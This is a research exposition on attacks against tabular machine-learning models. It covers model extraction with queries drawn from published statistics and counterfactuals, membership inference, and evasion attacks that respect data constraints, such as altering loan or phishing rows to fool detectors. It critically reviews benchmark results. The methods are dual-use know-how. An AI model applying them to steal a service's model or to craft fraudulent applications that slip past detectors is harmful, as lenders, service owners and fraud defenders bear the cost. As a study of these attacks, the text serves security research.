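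Labels alone can still reveal membership if the attacker can add rows to the context. Wahdany and colleagues also tested an attack that inserts copies of the record with the same feature values but the wrong label until the prediction changes. Members need more of these copies because the context already contains the record with its correct label. This attack reached an AUC of 0.81 and found 29.7% of members at the threshold that flagged 1% of non-members.

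## Copying a model with queries drawn from published statistics

An attacker who wants to copy a model but has no real rows to query it with can generate rows from published averages. Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021) tested this attack, which they call TEMPEST, in *First to Possess His Statistics*. It worked well on three tables with at most 32 features and less well on one with 279, but that table also differs from the others in ways besides width.

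### How TEMPEST makes its queries

TEMPEST generates each numerical column independently. If the attacker knows a column's mean and variance, TEMPEST samples values from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. If the attacker knows only the minimum and maximum, it samples uniformly between them. The attacker submits the generated rows to the target model and trains a copy on its outputs.

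The service itself may supply the statistics. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues noted that the prediction service BigML gave users the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature.

Attacks designed for images don't need published statistics. All pixels share one known scale, so an attacker who generates pictures with values between 0 and 1 knows how to convert them. A lending service, however, takes income in euros and often standardises it internally. Suppose the training mean is 40,000 euros and the standard deviation is 15,000. If the attacker submits incomes between 0 and 1, every query describes someone who earns at most one euro. The model then always receives an income value of about −2.67, so the copy learns nothing about how income affects the model's output.

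TEMPEST draws incomes in euros around the published mean, so the service's scaling turns them into ordinary inputs. The attacker still has to choose a scaling for the copy, but can try several on the same answers. The copies were most reliably accurate when they used the same scaling as the original model.

### Results on four tables

Tasumi and colleagues trained each original model on a fifth of a table's rows, calculated the statistics from another fifth and tested the copies on the rest. The originals and the copies were small neural networks. Means and variances produced better copies than minimums and maximums on all four tables.

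The fidelity figures below come from a test in which the attacker had some real rows as well as invented ones. The last column gives the gain over using invented rows alone. The attacker made 1,900 queries for Arrhythmia, a table of heart patients, and 500 for each of the other tables.

| Dataset | Features | Rows | Classes | Accuracy of the original | Fidelity of the copy | Gain from real rows |
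|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9 | 768 | 2 | 76.1% | 94.1% | 0.3 points |
| Adult | 14 | 32,600 | 2 | 81.7% | 88.3% | 0.02 points |
| Cancer | 32 | 569 | 2 | 98.9% | 99.2% | 0.06 points |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | 452 | 16 | 64.3% | 77.0% | 6.7 points |

Copying the model with invented rows alone gave a fidelity of about 70% on Arrhythmia. Fidelity there was still rising with more queries, from 34% with 76 queries to 55% with 380. On the other tables, it changed by at most about one percentage point between 100 and 500 queries.

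Tasumi and colleagues also tried queries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which they treated as already scaled. The resulting copies were about as accurate as TEMPEST's on Adult and Diabetes, but had far lower accuracy and fidelity on Arrhythmia. Tasumi and colleagues attribute this to Arrhythmia's number of columns.

The range of the uniform values may also have contributed. The original models standardised their columns. If the values were fed to the models unchanged, every column of every query lay between its mean and one standard deviation above it, and almost no patient has all 279 measurements in that range.

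A third attack, from a 2019 study called PRADA, starts from a few real rows and perturbs them. It had higher fidelity than TEMPEST on Adult and Diabetes but lower on Cancer and Arrhythmia, the two widest tables. On Arrhythmia it started from 76 real rows.

### Few rows and many classes

Arrhythmia's 452 rows and 16 classes make it a poor test of the effect of width. The original model learned from about 90 patients, fewer than six per class on average, so its decision boundaries may be irregular and hard to copy with any queries. Agreement is also harder to reach with more classes. A copy that guesses at random agrees with the original half the time with two classes and about 6% of the time with 16. At the largest budget, the attacker also had 113 real rows, more than the original model had learned from, which further complicates the result.

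MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, doesn't have the same shortage of rows. It has 784 columns, one per pixel, and ten classes. In a test on MNIST, TEMPEST's fidelity was 36.2% after 37,500 queries, compared with 95.8% for the attack that starts from real rows. Without its real rows, that attack reached 24.9%. Neighbouring pixels in a digit tend to be dark or light together, but TEMPEST draws each pixel independently, so its queries look like static. A wide table whose columns depend less on each other may be easier to attack.

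### Statistics from medical publications

Published statistics may describe a different population from the one in the dataset. For a more realistic test on the Diabetes dataset, Tasumi and colleagues took means and variances for glucose, blood pressure, insulin, body mass index and age from two medical publications, which covered only patients with diabetes. For the remaining three features, they drew values between 0 and 1. The copied model's accuracy was about 15 points lower, and its fidelity about 30 points lower, than when they used statistics from the dataset itself.

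Tasumi and colleagues mainly blame the lack of statistics for healthy patients. The queries and the copy's scaling were both centred on diabetic patients, so the copy misclassified healthy ones. It correctly classified every diabetic patient, which they consider encouraging, but a copy that labelled everyone diabetic would do the same.

Magara and colleagues found that very rough statistics can be enough if they cover all the classes. They used an older attack that changes one column of a row at a time, and compared small steps from the row's current value with small steps from the column's quartiles, the three values that divide its entries into four equal groups. LIME's explanations include these quartiles. On a table of crops, stepping from the quartiles raised fidelity by 15 to 41 points, depending on the type of model.

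The attacker did not need the service's quartiles. In the 12 cases where quartiles clearly helped, quartiles from the attacker's own rows did better than the service's by 0.7 points on average. For a logistic regression on the crop table, quartiles from 17 rows, one per class, raised fidelity by 40.7 points, while the service's raised it by 40.9.

Magara and colleagues then gave the attacker rows from only some classes, such as 6 of the 17 crops. The service's quartiles now did better than the attacker's by 5.4 points on average, but the attacker's quartiles still raised fidelity by about 20 points compared with using no quartiles.

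### What independent draws lose

Even perfect statistics for each column leave out how columns vary together. If the attacker draws values for the lender's two debt columns independently, about half of the invented applicants will have standardised debts further apart than those of nearly any real applicant. With ten such pairs of columns, only about one invented applicant in a thousand would look ordinary on all of them.

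The copy may then miss rules that depend on several columns. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart condition when three measurements are all in their top 5%, and this happens in 1% of patients because one illness raises all three. If each measurement is drawn independently, the combination appears on average once in 8,000 queries. An attacker with 1,900 queries would probably never see it, and without it the copy could not learn the rule.

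For other models, unrealistic queries cost nothing. If a logistic regression returns exact probabilities, each query gives the attacker one linear equation,

log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b.

With d columns there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for all of them. A two-class model with 279 columns would take 280 queries. The rows don't need to describe possible people, because the same weights apply everywhere. Tramèr and colleagues used this method with 1,485 queries to copy a logistic regression trained on Adult and hosted by Amazon. The copy agreed with the original on every row they tested.

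*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) measures how much the source of the queries matters when copying a neural network trained on 11 features of the Adult dataset. The attack trains the copy on each query and its counterfactual, which lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

The table below gives the copies' fidelity on real rows. The ranges cover attackers with and without knowledge of the network's architecture, and services that produced counterfactuals with and without training data.

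| Source of the queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 89.0–89.4% | 94.2–94.9% |
| Each column drawn independently from its real distribution | 86.2–86.5% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Each column drawn uniformly | 81.6–82.3% | 83.7–85.8% |

With 1,000 queries, ignoring the relationships between columns lowered the copy's score by only one or two points. Ignoring each column's distribution as well lowered it by about another eight. The first drop may be larger on a wide table, which has many more relationships between columns than Adult does. The attacker in the second row also knew each column's full distribution, whereas TEMPEST needs only its mean and variance.

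The uniform queries worked less well than their fidelity of about 85% suggests. Aïvodji and colleagues trained another copy without counterfactuals, on 8,059 real rows. Its fidelity was 81.3% and its accuracy was 76.1%. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so this copy probably learned to predict that for nearly everyone. If so, the uniform queries with counterfactuals did only two to five points better than giving everyone the same answer.

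This also weakens one of Aïvodji and colleagues' comparisons. They report that an attack using counterfactuals and uniform queries beat an ordinary attack that had eight times as many labels and knew the data distribution. But the ordinary attack's copy gives nearly everyone the same answer, so beating it is little evidence of how much counterfactuals help.

### Which rows to test the copy on

A copy's fidelity to the original model depends on the rows used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on both rows like the training data and rows drawn uniformly from the whole input space, and a copy can do well on one set and badly on the other.

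Suppose x₁ = x₂ in all real rows and both columns range from 0 to 1. The original model predicts yes if x₁ > 0.5, and the copy predicts yes if (x₁ + x₂)/2 > 0.5. Their predictions match on every real row but on only 75% of uniformly drawn rows.

The opposite can happen when real rows occupy a small part of the space. If they lie within a fifth of the range of each of ten columns, they occupy about one ten-millionth of the space. A copy could be wrong about every real row and still agree with the original on more than 99.9999% of rows drawn uniformly from the space. Tramèr and colleagues estimated uniform agreement from 10,000 rows. That gave a stable figure for their models, but a sample of that size would almost certainly miss a region this small.

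An attacker who wants to offer a competing service needs a copy that matches the original model on real customers. An attacker who wants to use the copy to plan an evasion attack also needs it to match on altered rows, so testing it on real rows is not enough. Testing it on uniformly sampled rows may not be enough either, because most of them can be far from any row the attacker would submit.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend using uniformly sampled rows to test a claim that an attack has recovered the whole model, because real rows may never reach some branches of a decision tree. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) aim for a copy that agrees with the original model on every possible row. Their attack on decision trees and forests starts with a box that contains the entire input space. It queries for the row closest to the box's centre that the model puts in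 a different class from the centre, and splits the box there. It repeats this in each smaller box until every box has a single class.

The copy is exact, but it can require many queries when the model uses many columns. In the worst case, copying a model with one threshold in each of 20 columns takes about two million queries, and each additional column with a threshold doubles that. A tree with few leaves takes far fewer, because large boxes are soon found to contain a single class. Magara and colleagues point out that services rarely let users ask for the nearest counterfactual inside a chosen box.

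### TabExtractor and TabKD

Newer attacks choose invented rows based on how the model responds to them. TabExtractor (Jin, Yin and Tang, 2025) uses the entropy of the model's answer, a measure of its uncertainty, to guide how it generates queries. It doesn't need the model's gradients, so it works on tree ensembles as well as neural networks.

Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026) argue that TabExtractor's queries can cluster in a few regions and miss important combinations of values. Their method, TabKD, first divides each column into eight bins, placing the edges so that the original model's predictions are similar within a bin and differ between bins. It then trains a generator to spread queries evenly over every combination of bins for each pair of columns, while favouring rows on which the copy and the original disagree.

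TabKD largely ignores whether its queries are realistic. For the lender's two debts, it would aim to send as many queries with a high mortgage debt and a low total debt as with two high debts, although the first combination is impossible.

Pereira and colleagues tested TabKD and TabExtractor on four two-class tables (Adult, Cancer, Mushroom and a table of credit-card customers) and four types of model. Across the 16 combinations, fidelity on real rows averaged 89.5% for TabKD and 80.9% for TabExtractor. TabKD had the highest fidelity of six methods in 14 of the 16. The learned bins mattered most on Adult, where replacing them with bins of equal width reduced agreement with a boosted-tree model from 81% to 42%. They made little difference on Mushroom.

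The comparison probably favours TabKD. Pereira and colleagues had to reimplement TabExtractor because its developers had not released their code. They also limited the competing methods to 9,600 queries. TabKD trains for 630 steps with batches of 128 rows, so it uses about 80,000 queries if each step submits a new batch.

Some of the competing copies were also surprisingly poor. Aïvodji and colleagues' method reached only 59% to 69% on Adult, far below its original results and probably below what giving every row the same answer would achieve. On the credit-card table, TabExtractor's copy of a neural network agreed with the original on 90.1% of rows, but its AUC was only 0.52, so it could hardly tell customers who would default from the rest. Its high fidelity probably came from giving most customers the same answer.

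These tests give little evidence about wide tables, because Pereira and colleagues' tables have 14 to 30 features and Magara and colleagues' have 7 to 30. Covering every pairwise combination of values would not be much harder in a wider table, since each row contains one combination for every pair of columns. If all bins are equally likely, about 650 random rows are enough to cover practically every pairwise combination in a table with 30 columns, and about 940 are enough with 279. But seeing two values together once doesn't show how the other 277 columns would change the model's answer.

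## Evasion attacks that must obey the rules of the data

An attacker with a good copy of a lender's model can use it to look for changes that turn a refusal into an approval. But the altered application may never reach the real model. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on tabular neural networks, describes systems that reject any row that breaks the rules of the data.

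Some researchers have concluded that these rules make tabular models hard to attack. Others blame the low success rates on attacks that handled the rules badly.

### Three kinds of constraint

Suppose an applicant borrows 10,000 euros at 1% interest a month and repays the loan in 36 equal instalments. With a monthly rate r and a term of n months, each instalment is

amount × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ),

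or about 332 euros.

Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint, and all three apply to this loan. A mutability constraint fixes the applicant's date of birth. A structural constraint rules out a term of 41.7 months if the lender offers only 36 or 60 months. The instalment formula is an inter-feature constraint. If the attacker raises the amount to 11,000 euros and leaves the instalment at 332, each value is ordinary on its own, but the row is impossible because the instalment should be about 365.

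The instalment rule holds by definition, but other relations have rare exceptions. *CaFA* uses a table of bank customers with the rule that students are single and no older than 35, which 99.8% of the customers obey. A married 40-year-old student would break this rule but could still exist. A bank that enforced it would reject a few honest customers, and an attacker who respected it would miss some usable rows.

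The rules that matter also depend on which columns the attacker controls. If the lender calculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term, the attacker cannot submit an inconsistent instalment, but every change to the amount also changes the instalment. Simonetto and colleagues point out that credit-scoring models often receive features calculated internally in this way, and that the attacker may not know the formulas.

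Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 33 consider mutability, 38 consider types and ranges, 28 consider relations between columns, and only 13 consider all three. In 14 studies, the researchers wrote the relations down by hand, and in five they extracted them from the data automatically. Thirteen studies use another approach, which relies mostly on generative models to reproduce the relations, although such models often break them.

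Even fewer studies check whether the altered row keeps its true class. Dyrmishi and colleagues found six. They also cite Kireev and colleagues, who object that an attack is a threat whenever the attacker gets the desired result with a feasible row, even if the row's true class has changed.

### Penalties, repairs and searches

One way to handle constraints is to penalise violations. The attacker looks for an altered row x′ that maximises

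L(f(x′), y) − λ·v(x′),

where L measures how wrong the model's prediction is, v measures how badly the row breaks the rules, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the loan, v could be the difference between the stated and the correct instalment, which is 33 euros in the impossible row. For a rule of the form g(x) ≤ 0, it could be max(0, g(x)).

A gradient attack can follow the slope of this whole expression if the rules are smooth enough. But a penalty only discourages violations, so the best row may still break the rules if λ is small. If λ is large, the attack may hardly change the prediction. In *CaFA*'s experiments, an earlier penalty attack called C-PGD fooled a neural network on at least 99% of rows in each of three tables, but only 4% to 26% of the altered rows obeyed the rules.

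A second approach is to alter the row first and then project it, meaning replace it with a nearby valid row. To satisfy type and range rules, the attacker can round numbers, clip them to the permitted range and choose one value for each categorical column. For an exact relation, the attacker can recalculate one column from the others. When no formula is known, Itzhakev and colleagues fit regression models that predict the dependent columns, provided the dependencies are not circular. *CaFA* gives the rules to a general-purpose logic solver, which looks for values that satisfy all of them.

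The third approach searches among candidate rows. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a method by Kireev and colleagues that builds a network of feasible rows. Each link is a permitted change with a cost, and the attack looks for the path with the lowest total cost to a row that the model puts in another class. MOEVA, a genetic algorithm, evolves altered rows over many generations, favouring those that mislead the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. It uses no gradients, so the rules do not have to be smooth, but it is slower.

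Simonetto and colleagues combine two attacks in their Constrained Adaptive Attack. It first runs a fast gradient attack that includes both penalties and repairs, then runs MOEVA on the rows where the first attack failed.

### How a repair can undo an attack

Suppose the lender's model rejects any loan with an instalment above 350 euros, and the applicant wants 11,000 euros over 36 months, which gives an instalment of 365 euros. A gradient attack that ignores the rules would lower the instalment column to 345, and the model would approve the loan. If the attacker then repairs the row by recalculating the instalment from the amount, the instalment returns to 365 and the model rejects the loan again.

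A different repair would keep the instalment at 345 euros and lower the loan amount to about 10,390. The model would still approve, but the applicant would get a smaller loan. A search among valid rows might instead find the 60-month term, which lowers the instalment on the full 11,000 euros to about 245.

In both cases, the applicant has applied for a loan with lower instalments. The rule protects this model completely, because an attacker cannot change the only column the model relies on without changing the actual loan. A model that also relied on a column outside the rule might still be open to attack.

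*CaFA* measures how often repairs undo attacks on real tables. The system first mines rules, called denial constraints, from the training data. Each rule lists comparisons between two rows that must not all be true. The experiments used the 5,000 highest-ranked rules for each table. The attack follows the gradient while keeping types and categories valid, and changes no ordered column by more than a thirtieth of its range. A solver then repairs the row, changing as few columns as it can.

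The table below shows results for an ordinary neural network with five hidden layers.

| Dataset | Features | Stage | Misclassified | Obeys the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 10 | Before repair | 99.8% | 19.4% | 19.3% |
| | | After repair | 78.5% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank customers | 11 | Before repair | 77.1% | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| | | After repair | 54.5% | 56.7% | 28.4% |
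| Adult | 13 | Before repair | 86.6% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| | | After repair | 72.6% | 54.0% | 32.5% |

Repair lowered the share of misclassified rows by 14 to 23 percentage points. It was still worthwhile because far more rows obeyed the rules afterwards, and the share that were both misclassified and obeyed the rules rose on every table.

The mined rules also reject some real rows, about 5% on the phishing table, 12% on the bank table and 15% on Adult, so even a perfect attack might not reach a 100% success rate. But the success rate also counts rows that the model misclassified before the attack. The network misclassified 11% of unaltered bank customers, so up to 11 points of the 28.4% may not be due to the attack.

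The attacks also differ in how many columns they change and by how much. On the phishing table, the successful, rule-abiding rows differed from the originals in 5.5 of the 10 columns on average, and the largest change was about 1% of a column's range. A variant that freezes the least useful columns changed only 3.1 columns, by up to about 2% of the range, but succeeded on 58.5% of rows instead of 67.0%. An earlier version of MOEVA changed only two columns but moved one of them by about 20% of its range, and succeeded on 43.5% of rows. Whether two large changes or five small ones take more effort depends on the columns.

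### Do constraints protect the model?

In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, which first appeared in 2020, Mathov and colleagues present an attack for tables with mixed, related columns. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the attack converts each row into a continuous representation, perturbs that representation and projects the result back to permitted values. Itzhakev and colleagues say that it adjusts correlated features together, but that Mathov and colleagues did not evaluate whether the resulting rows were coherent. The method supports the view that attackers need special techniques for tables, which is a weaker claim than saying the constraints protect models.

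Sheatsley and colleagues concluded in 2021 that constraints make models more robust. They mined rules from data with an algorithm by Valiant and added the rules to two attacks. According to *CaFA*, both attacks succeeded on 60% of rows in the phishing table.

*CaFA* repeats the test with the same kind of rules, and its attack succeeds on 87.6% of rows, compared with 67.1% for a tuned standard gradient attack. The gap is larger on the other tables. On the bank table, the standard attack succeeds on 26.9% of rows and *CaFA*'s on 88.5%, and on Adult the figures are 51.2% and 83.2%. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from weak attacks. *CaFA* attributes its better results mainly to step sizes that suit each column and to repairs that change few columns.

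The standard attack on the bank table also did worse with repair. Without repair, 54.3% of the altered rows were both misclassified and valid, about twice as many as with it. A repair that changed only invalid rows could not have reduced that number, so the solver presumably changed some valid rows too, unless the two runs used different settings.

These results may understate the protection that constraints offer, because Valiant's rules are weak. *CaFA* tested how many violations each set of rules detects by changing a value in real bank customers' records so that each record broke a known relation. The 51,000 rules mined with Valiant's algorithm detected only 7.9% of these violations, whereas the 5,000 denial constraints detected 75.1%. Under the denial constraints, *CaFA*'s success rate on the bank table was 28.4%, less than a third of its rate under Valiant's rules.

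Both positions therefore explain part of the results. The standard gradient attack, with a very loose limit on its changes, fooled the network on every row of all three tables, but at most 5% of those rows obeyed the denial constraints. *CaFA* raised the share of rows that both fooled the network and obeyed the constraints to between 28% and 67%. Better attacks might raise it further, so the remaining gap is an upper limit on the protection these rules provide.

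Obeying mined rules also does not guarantee that an attacker can use the altered row. *CaFA* describes a small case study in which researchers tried to edit 11 real phishing pages by hand to match their altered rows. At best, about 55% of the pages both still worked and evaded the detector. Adding the mined rules did not improve on the version of the attack that only kept the number of changed columns small, because the rules missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links.

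Defenders can also add rules by calculating new 0/1 columns from important existing ones, a method that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe. Every real row satisfies the new relations automatically, but an attack that does not account for them is likely to break them. An attacker who knows the formulas could recalculate the extra columns as easily as they could recalculate the loan instalment.

### Stronger attacks and wider tables

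Simonetto and colleagues tested their combined attack on five types of neural network and five tabular datasets with known rules. The table below lists the datasets in order of their number of columns and gives the average accuracy of the five networks after ordinary training, calculated from the published results for each network.

| Dataset | Features | Rules | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Range under attack |
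|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 28 | 9 | 67.7% | 12.9% | 0–53.6% |
| URL (phishing) | 63 | 14 | 93.4% | 27.6% | 8.9–58.0% |
| WiDS (intensive care) | 186 | 31 | 76.6% | 42.5% | 5.3–60.9% |
| CTU (network traffic) | 756 | 360 | 95.9% | 65.1% | 0–95.3% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 95.4% | 94.6% | 93.0–97.0% |

The loan results are strong evidence that constraints are not enough to protect a model. One network's accuracy fell from 68.3% to zero, although every successful attack had to satisfy nine nonlinear rules. The malware results look like evidence that constraints are enough, since none of the five networks lost more than two points.

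The choice of network mattered as much as the data. On CTU, which has 360 rules, two networks lost no accuracy, while TabNet's fell from 96% to zero. Training on attacked rows raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack on the loan table from 7.9% to 70.3%, with the same columns and rules.

However, some of this robustness may come from a bias toward one class. After the same kind of training, TabNet's accuracy on unattacked loan rows was 0.0%. Even a model that gave every applicant the same answer would be right about one of the two classes, so the published accuracies probably cover only the class that the attacker wants to change, here refused applicants. A model that refused everyone would then score 100% with or without an attack.

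Testing a model with an attack that ignores the rules can also be misleading. Simonetto and colleagues found that, among models with ordinary training, resistance to unconstrained attacks was unrelated to resistance to constrained ones. A lender who used unconstrained attacks to choose between models could pick one that is easy to fool with valid rows.

### More columns or more rules?

In the table above, the attack became less effective with each increase in the number of columns. It removed 81% of the networks' average accuracy on the loan dataset, 70% on URL, 45% on WiDS, 32% on CTU and 1% on Malware. The number of rules increases in the same order across the first four datasets, so we can't tell from them whether width or the rules weakened the attack. Malware is the exception, with the most columns and the fewest rules.

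That doesn't show that the number of columns is responsible, because Simonetto and colleagues report that most of Malware's 24,222 features take part in each of the seven rules. An attacker who changes one feature may have to adjust others to satisfy several rules at once. The networks might also resist an attack that ignored the rules, but Simonetto and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained attacks only on the other four tables.

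Godfrey and colleagues' formula for attacks confined to randomly chosen directions shows why a count of rules is a poor measure of difficulty. If r independent linear equations hold among d columns, only d − r directions remain, and the shortest successful attack becomes about

√(d / (d − r))

times as long. Even if all 360 rules on CTU were separate equations, the attack would be only 1.38 times as long. Seven equations among 24,222 columns would make practically no difference, however many columns each one contained.

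The result changes if the rules restrict the columns that the model relies on most. In the loan example, a single equation blocked the attack. Immutable features can also matter more than relations. If the model's weights were spread evenly over all 756 of CTU's columns and an attacker could change only 30 of them, the shortest attack would be about five times as long. Neither the number of columns nor the number of rules shows how many columns the attacker can change.

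*CaFA* varied only the rules and found that stricter ones made the attack harder. On the bank table, which always had 11 features, the attack's success rate fell from about 78% under rules that caught few violations to about 30% under rules that caught most. Some of the fall may reflect mistaken rules, since stricter sets also rejected more real customer rows. The strictest set caught every violation but accepted only 14.4% of real rows.

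None of these experiments varies the width while keeping the rules the same. *CaFA*'s tables have at most 13 features, and TabularBench's five tables differ in subject, number of rows and class balance as well as in width. Removing some of CTU's rules while keeping its 756 columns would show how much the rules contribute, and adding columns that no rule uses would show the effect of width.

### Success against subtlety

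*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five attacks designed for images can fool models while changing the data only subtly. The tests covered four models (logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers) and 11 tables with 5 to 105 columns after encoding. The attacks had full access to the models and did not have to preserve relations between columns.

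Three of the attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD, limit how much any single column can change. The other two, DeepFool and C&W, are designed to keep the total distance short. To measure subtlety, He and colleagues counted the changed columns, measured the distance from the original row and used the Mahalanobis distance to identify outliers.

The table below gives the share of altered rows that were outliers in the three datasets with both numbers and categories. The ranges cover the four models.

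| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

On Adult and COMPAS, a table of criminal-justice records, the three attacks that produced the most outliers also fooled the models most often. In the comparison of subtlety, these attacks could move each column by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a high outlier rate is not surprising. But on Electricity, C&W fooled three of the four models on nearly every row while producing few outliers, so a successful attack does not always have to be conspicuous.

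A low distance can also mean that the attack failed. On phoneme, a table of speech sounds with five columns, C&W left every row unchanged when it attacked logistic regression. Its distance was therefore zero, the best possible score for subtlety. The success rate counts all misclassified rows, so the attack would also get credit for the 29% that the model already got wrong.

High success rates can be just as misleading when nobody checks whether the altered rows obey the data's rules. Adult has eight categorical features encoded in 99 one-hot columns. Changing a feature's category changes two columns, so a valid row can differ from the original in at most 16 of them. PGD changed about half of the categorical columns. If that means the encoded columns, as the benchmark's feature counts suggest, these rows were invalid and a simple check would have rejected them.

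The other four attacks hardly changed any categories when they targeted the neural networks on Adult. FGSM, for instance, concentrated on the six numerical columns. Changing mostly numerical columns avoids most encoding errors and greatly reduces the number of columns the attack uses, but it does not keep the numerical values consistent with the categories or with each other.

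## Sampling realistic rows from generative models

An attacker who does not know a table's rules can fit a generative model to real rows to try to learn which combinations of values occur. The attacker then looks for a successful altered row only among those the model can produce. These rows are often closer to the bulk of the data than rows made by changing columns directly, but many still break the table's rules.

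### How an autoencoder alters a row

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that converts a row into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder that converts the code back into a row. Training adjusts both networks until the decoded row resembles the original. The code is too short to store every column separately, so the networks have to use the relationships between columns.

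Suppose an autoencoder compresses the lender's two standardised debts, which have a correlation of 0.95, into a single number. The best linear code is their sum divided by √2, and the decoder returns the code divided by √2 for both debts. An applicant with debts of 0.4 and 0.6 gets the code 0.71, which decodes to 0.5 and 0.5. Adding 0.5 to the code raises both decoded debts to 0.85. Changing the code always moves both decoded debts in the same direction, so it can't produce the opposite movements that make noisy rows stand out.

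In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder returns a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a code drawn at random from the distribution they define. The same row gets a slightly different code each time, so nearby codes have to decode to similar rows. A penalty also pulls the codes toward a standard normal distribution, which leaves fewer gaps between them.

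Some gaps remain. A decoder might return an age of 45 for the point halfway between the codes of a 20-year-old student and a 70-year-old pensioner, but it must still output one occupation.

He and colleagues built their 2025 attack on a VAE for mixed tables. For each categorical feature, the decoder returns a probability for every permitted value, and the most probable value goes into the row. The result always has exactly one category per feature, so the broken one-hot blocks that independent flips produce cannot occur. Training minimises

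numerical error + categorical error + β · KL + α · classification error.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a row's code distribution and the standard normal. The last term comes from a small classifier that predicts the row's class from its code. This term trains the encoder to separate the classes.

To attack a row with true class y, the attacker takes its mean code z and searches for a change δ that minimises

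λ · max(f_y(x̃) − max_{i≠y} f_i(x̃), 0) + ‖δ‖², with x̃ = decoder(z + δ).

Here f_i is the target model's score for class i. The first term falls to zero once another class has the highest score, and the second keeps the change in the code small. The search takes up to 300 gradient steps and needs full access to the target model.

Nothing in this expression prevents individual columns from changing. On Adult, the attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 features. Adding a penalty on the total change in the row cut the success rate from 51% to 29%, but the attack still changed about 4.6 features. An attacker who cannot change an applicant's age could copy the original age back into the decoded row, but the other columns might then be inconsistent with it.

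Nothing protects the true class either, so the decoded row may describe someone who deserves the loan.

### Results on six tables

He et al. attacked an ordinary neural network, TabTransformer and a differentiable decision tree. They compared their attack with FGSM and PGD, which change column values directly, and with two attacks on latent codes that they adapted from image research.

To combine success with realism, they defined the In-Distribution Success Rate (IDSR):

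IDSR = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

A row counts as an outlier if its code has a large Mahalanobis distance from the average code of the training rows. The table compares PGD with the VAE attack on the ordinary neural network.

| Dataset | Features | Rows | PGD: success | PGD: IDSR | VAE attack: success | VAE attack: IDSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8 | 45,312 | 62.6% | 62.6% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
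| Adult | 12 | 30,162 | 95.8% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 42.6% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 10,992 | 85.4% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| German | 19 | 1,000 | 89.5% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Covertype | 54 | 581,012 | 95.0% | 0% | 88.7% | 56.7% |
| Phishing | 86 | 11,430 | 96.8% | 0% | 98.0% | 80.6% |

On Covertype and Phishing, the tables with the most features, every row that PGD altered was an outlier. The VAE attack fooled the network about as often as PGD did, but its outlier rates were 36% and 18%. On Adult, the VAE attack produced far fewer outliers than PGD but fooled the network about half as often. On the small German credit table, it almost always failed.

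The number of features alone does not explain where PGD produced outliers. Its outlier rate was 78% on Adult, which has 12 features, and below 1% on Pendigits, which has 16. The latent code also did not always compress the table. For Electricity, it had eight numbers, the same as the number of features, so it did not have to exclude any direction.

### What the In-Distribution Success Rate leaves out

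IDSR multiplies the attack's success rate by the share of rows that are not outliers, so it may not equal the share of rows that both fool the model and look normal. On Adult, the VAE attack succeeded on 51.0% of rows and produced 16.5% outliers. The share of rows that met both conditions could therefore be anywhere from 34.5%, if every outlier fooled the model, to 51.0%, if none did. The published IDSR of 42.6% matches the true share only if success and outlier status are unrelated, but a row that moves farther is more likely both to change class and to be an outlier.

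The outlier test as printed is also too lenient, because it compares the Mahalanobis distance with a chi-squared cut-off meant for the squared distance. For a code of 16 numbers, the cut-off is 26.3, while the correct limit for the unsquared distance is 5.1. With normally distributed codes, the correct test would flag about 5% of real rows, or 25 out of 500. On Electricity, the test used in the experiments flagged none of the 500 rows that PGD had altered, which suggests that it was the lenient version.

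The test is also circular because the same autoencoder produces the rows and defines what counts as an outlier. The formula scores the code z + δ before the decoder turns it into a row, so the score stays the same even if the decoder returns a total debt that does not match its parts. The attack also minimises the length of δ, which tends to keep the score low. A fair test would check the rows against something that was not used to produce them, such as the table's known rules or a separately trained detector.

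### Searching in fewer dimensions without an autoencoder

An attacker can also restrict the search without fitting a generative model. *Less is More* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this for label-only attacks on image classifiers. One of these attacks, HopSkipJump, uses the labels of altered pictures to estimate which direction leads across the decision boundary. Garcia and colleagues made it search over a coarse grid, for example 4 by 4 values, and smoothly enlarged the grid to the size of the picture. Neighbouring pixels therefore changed together, as they usually do in real pictures.

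Realism was measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures using the internal features of a trained network. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. On CIFAR-10, the 4 by 4 grid lowered the FID from 0.240 to 0.012, but also lowered the success rate from 100% to 47%. A 16 by 16 grid gave an FID of 0.085 and a success rate of 98%.

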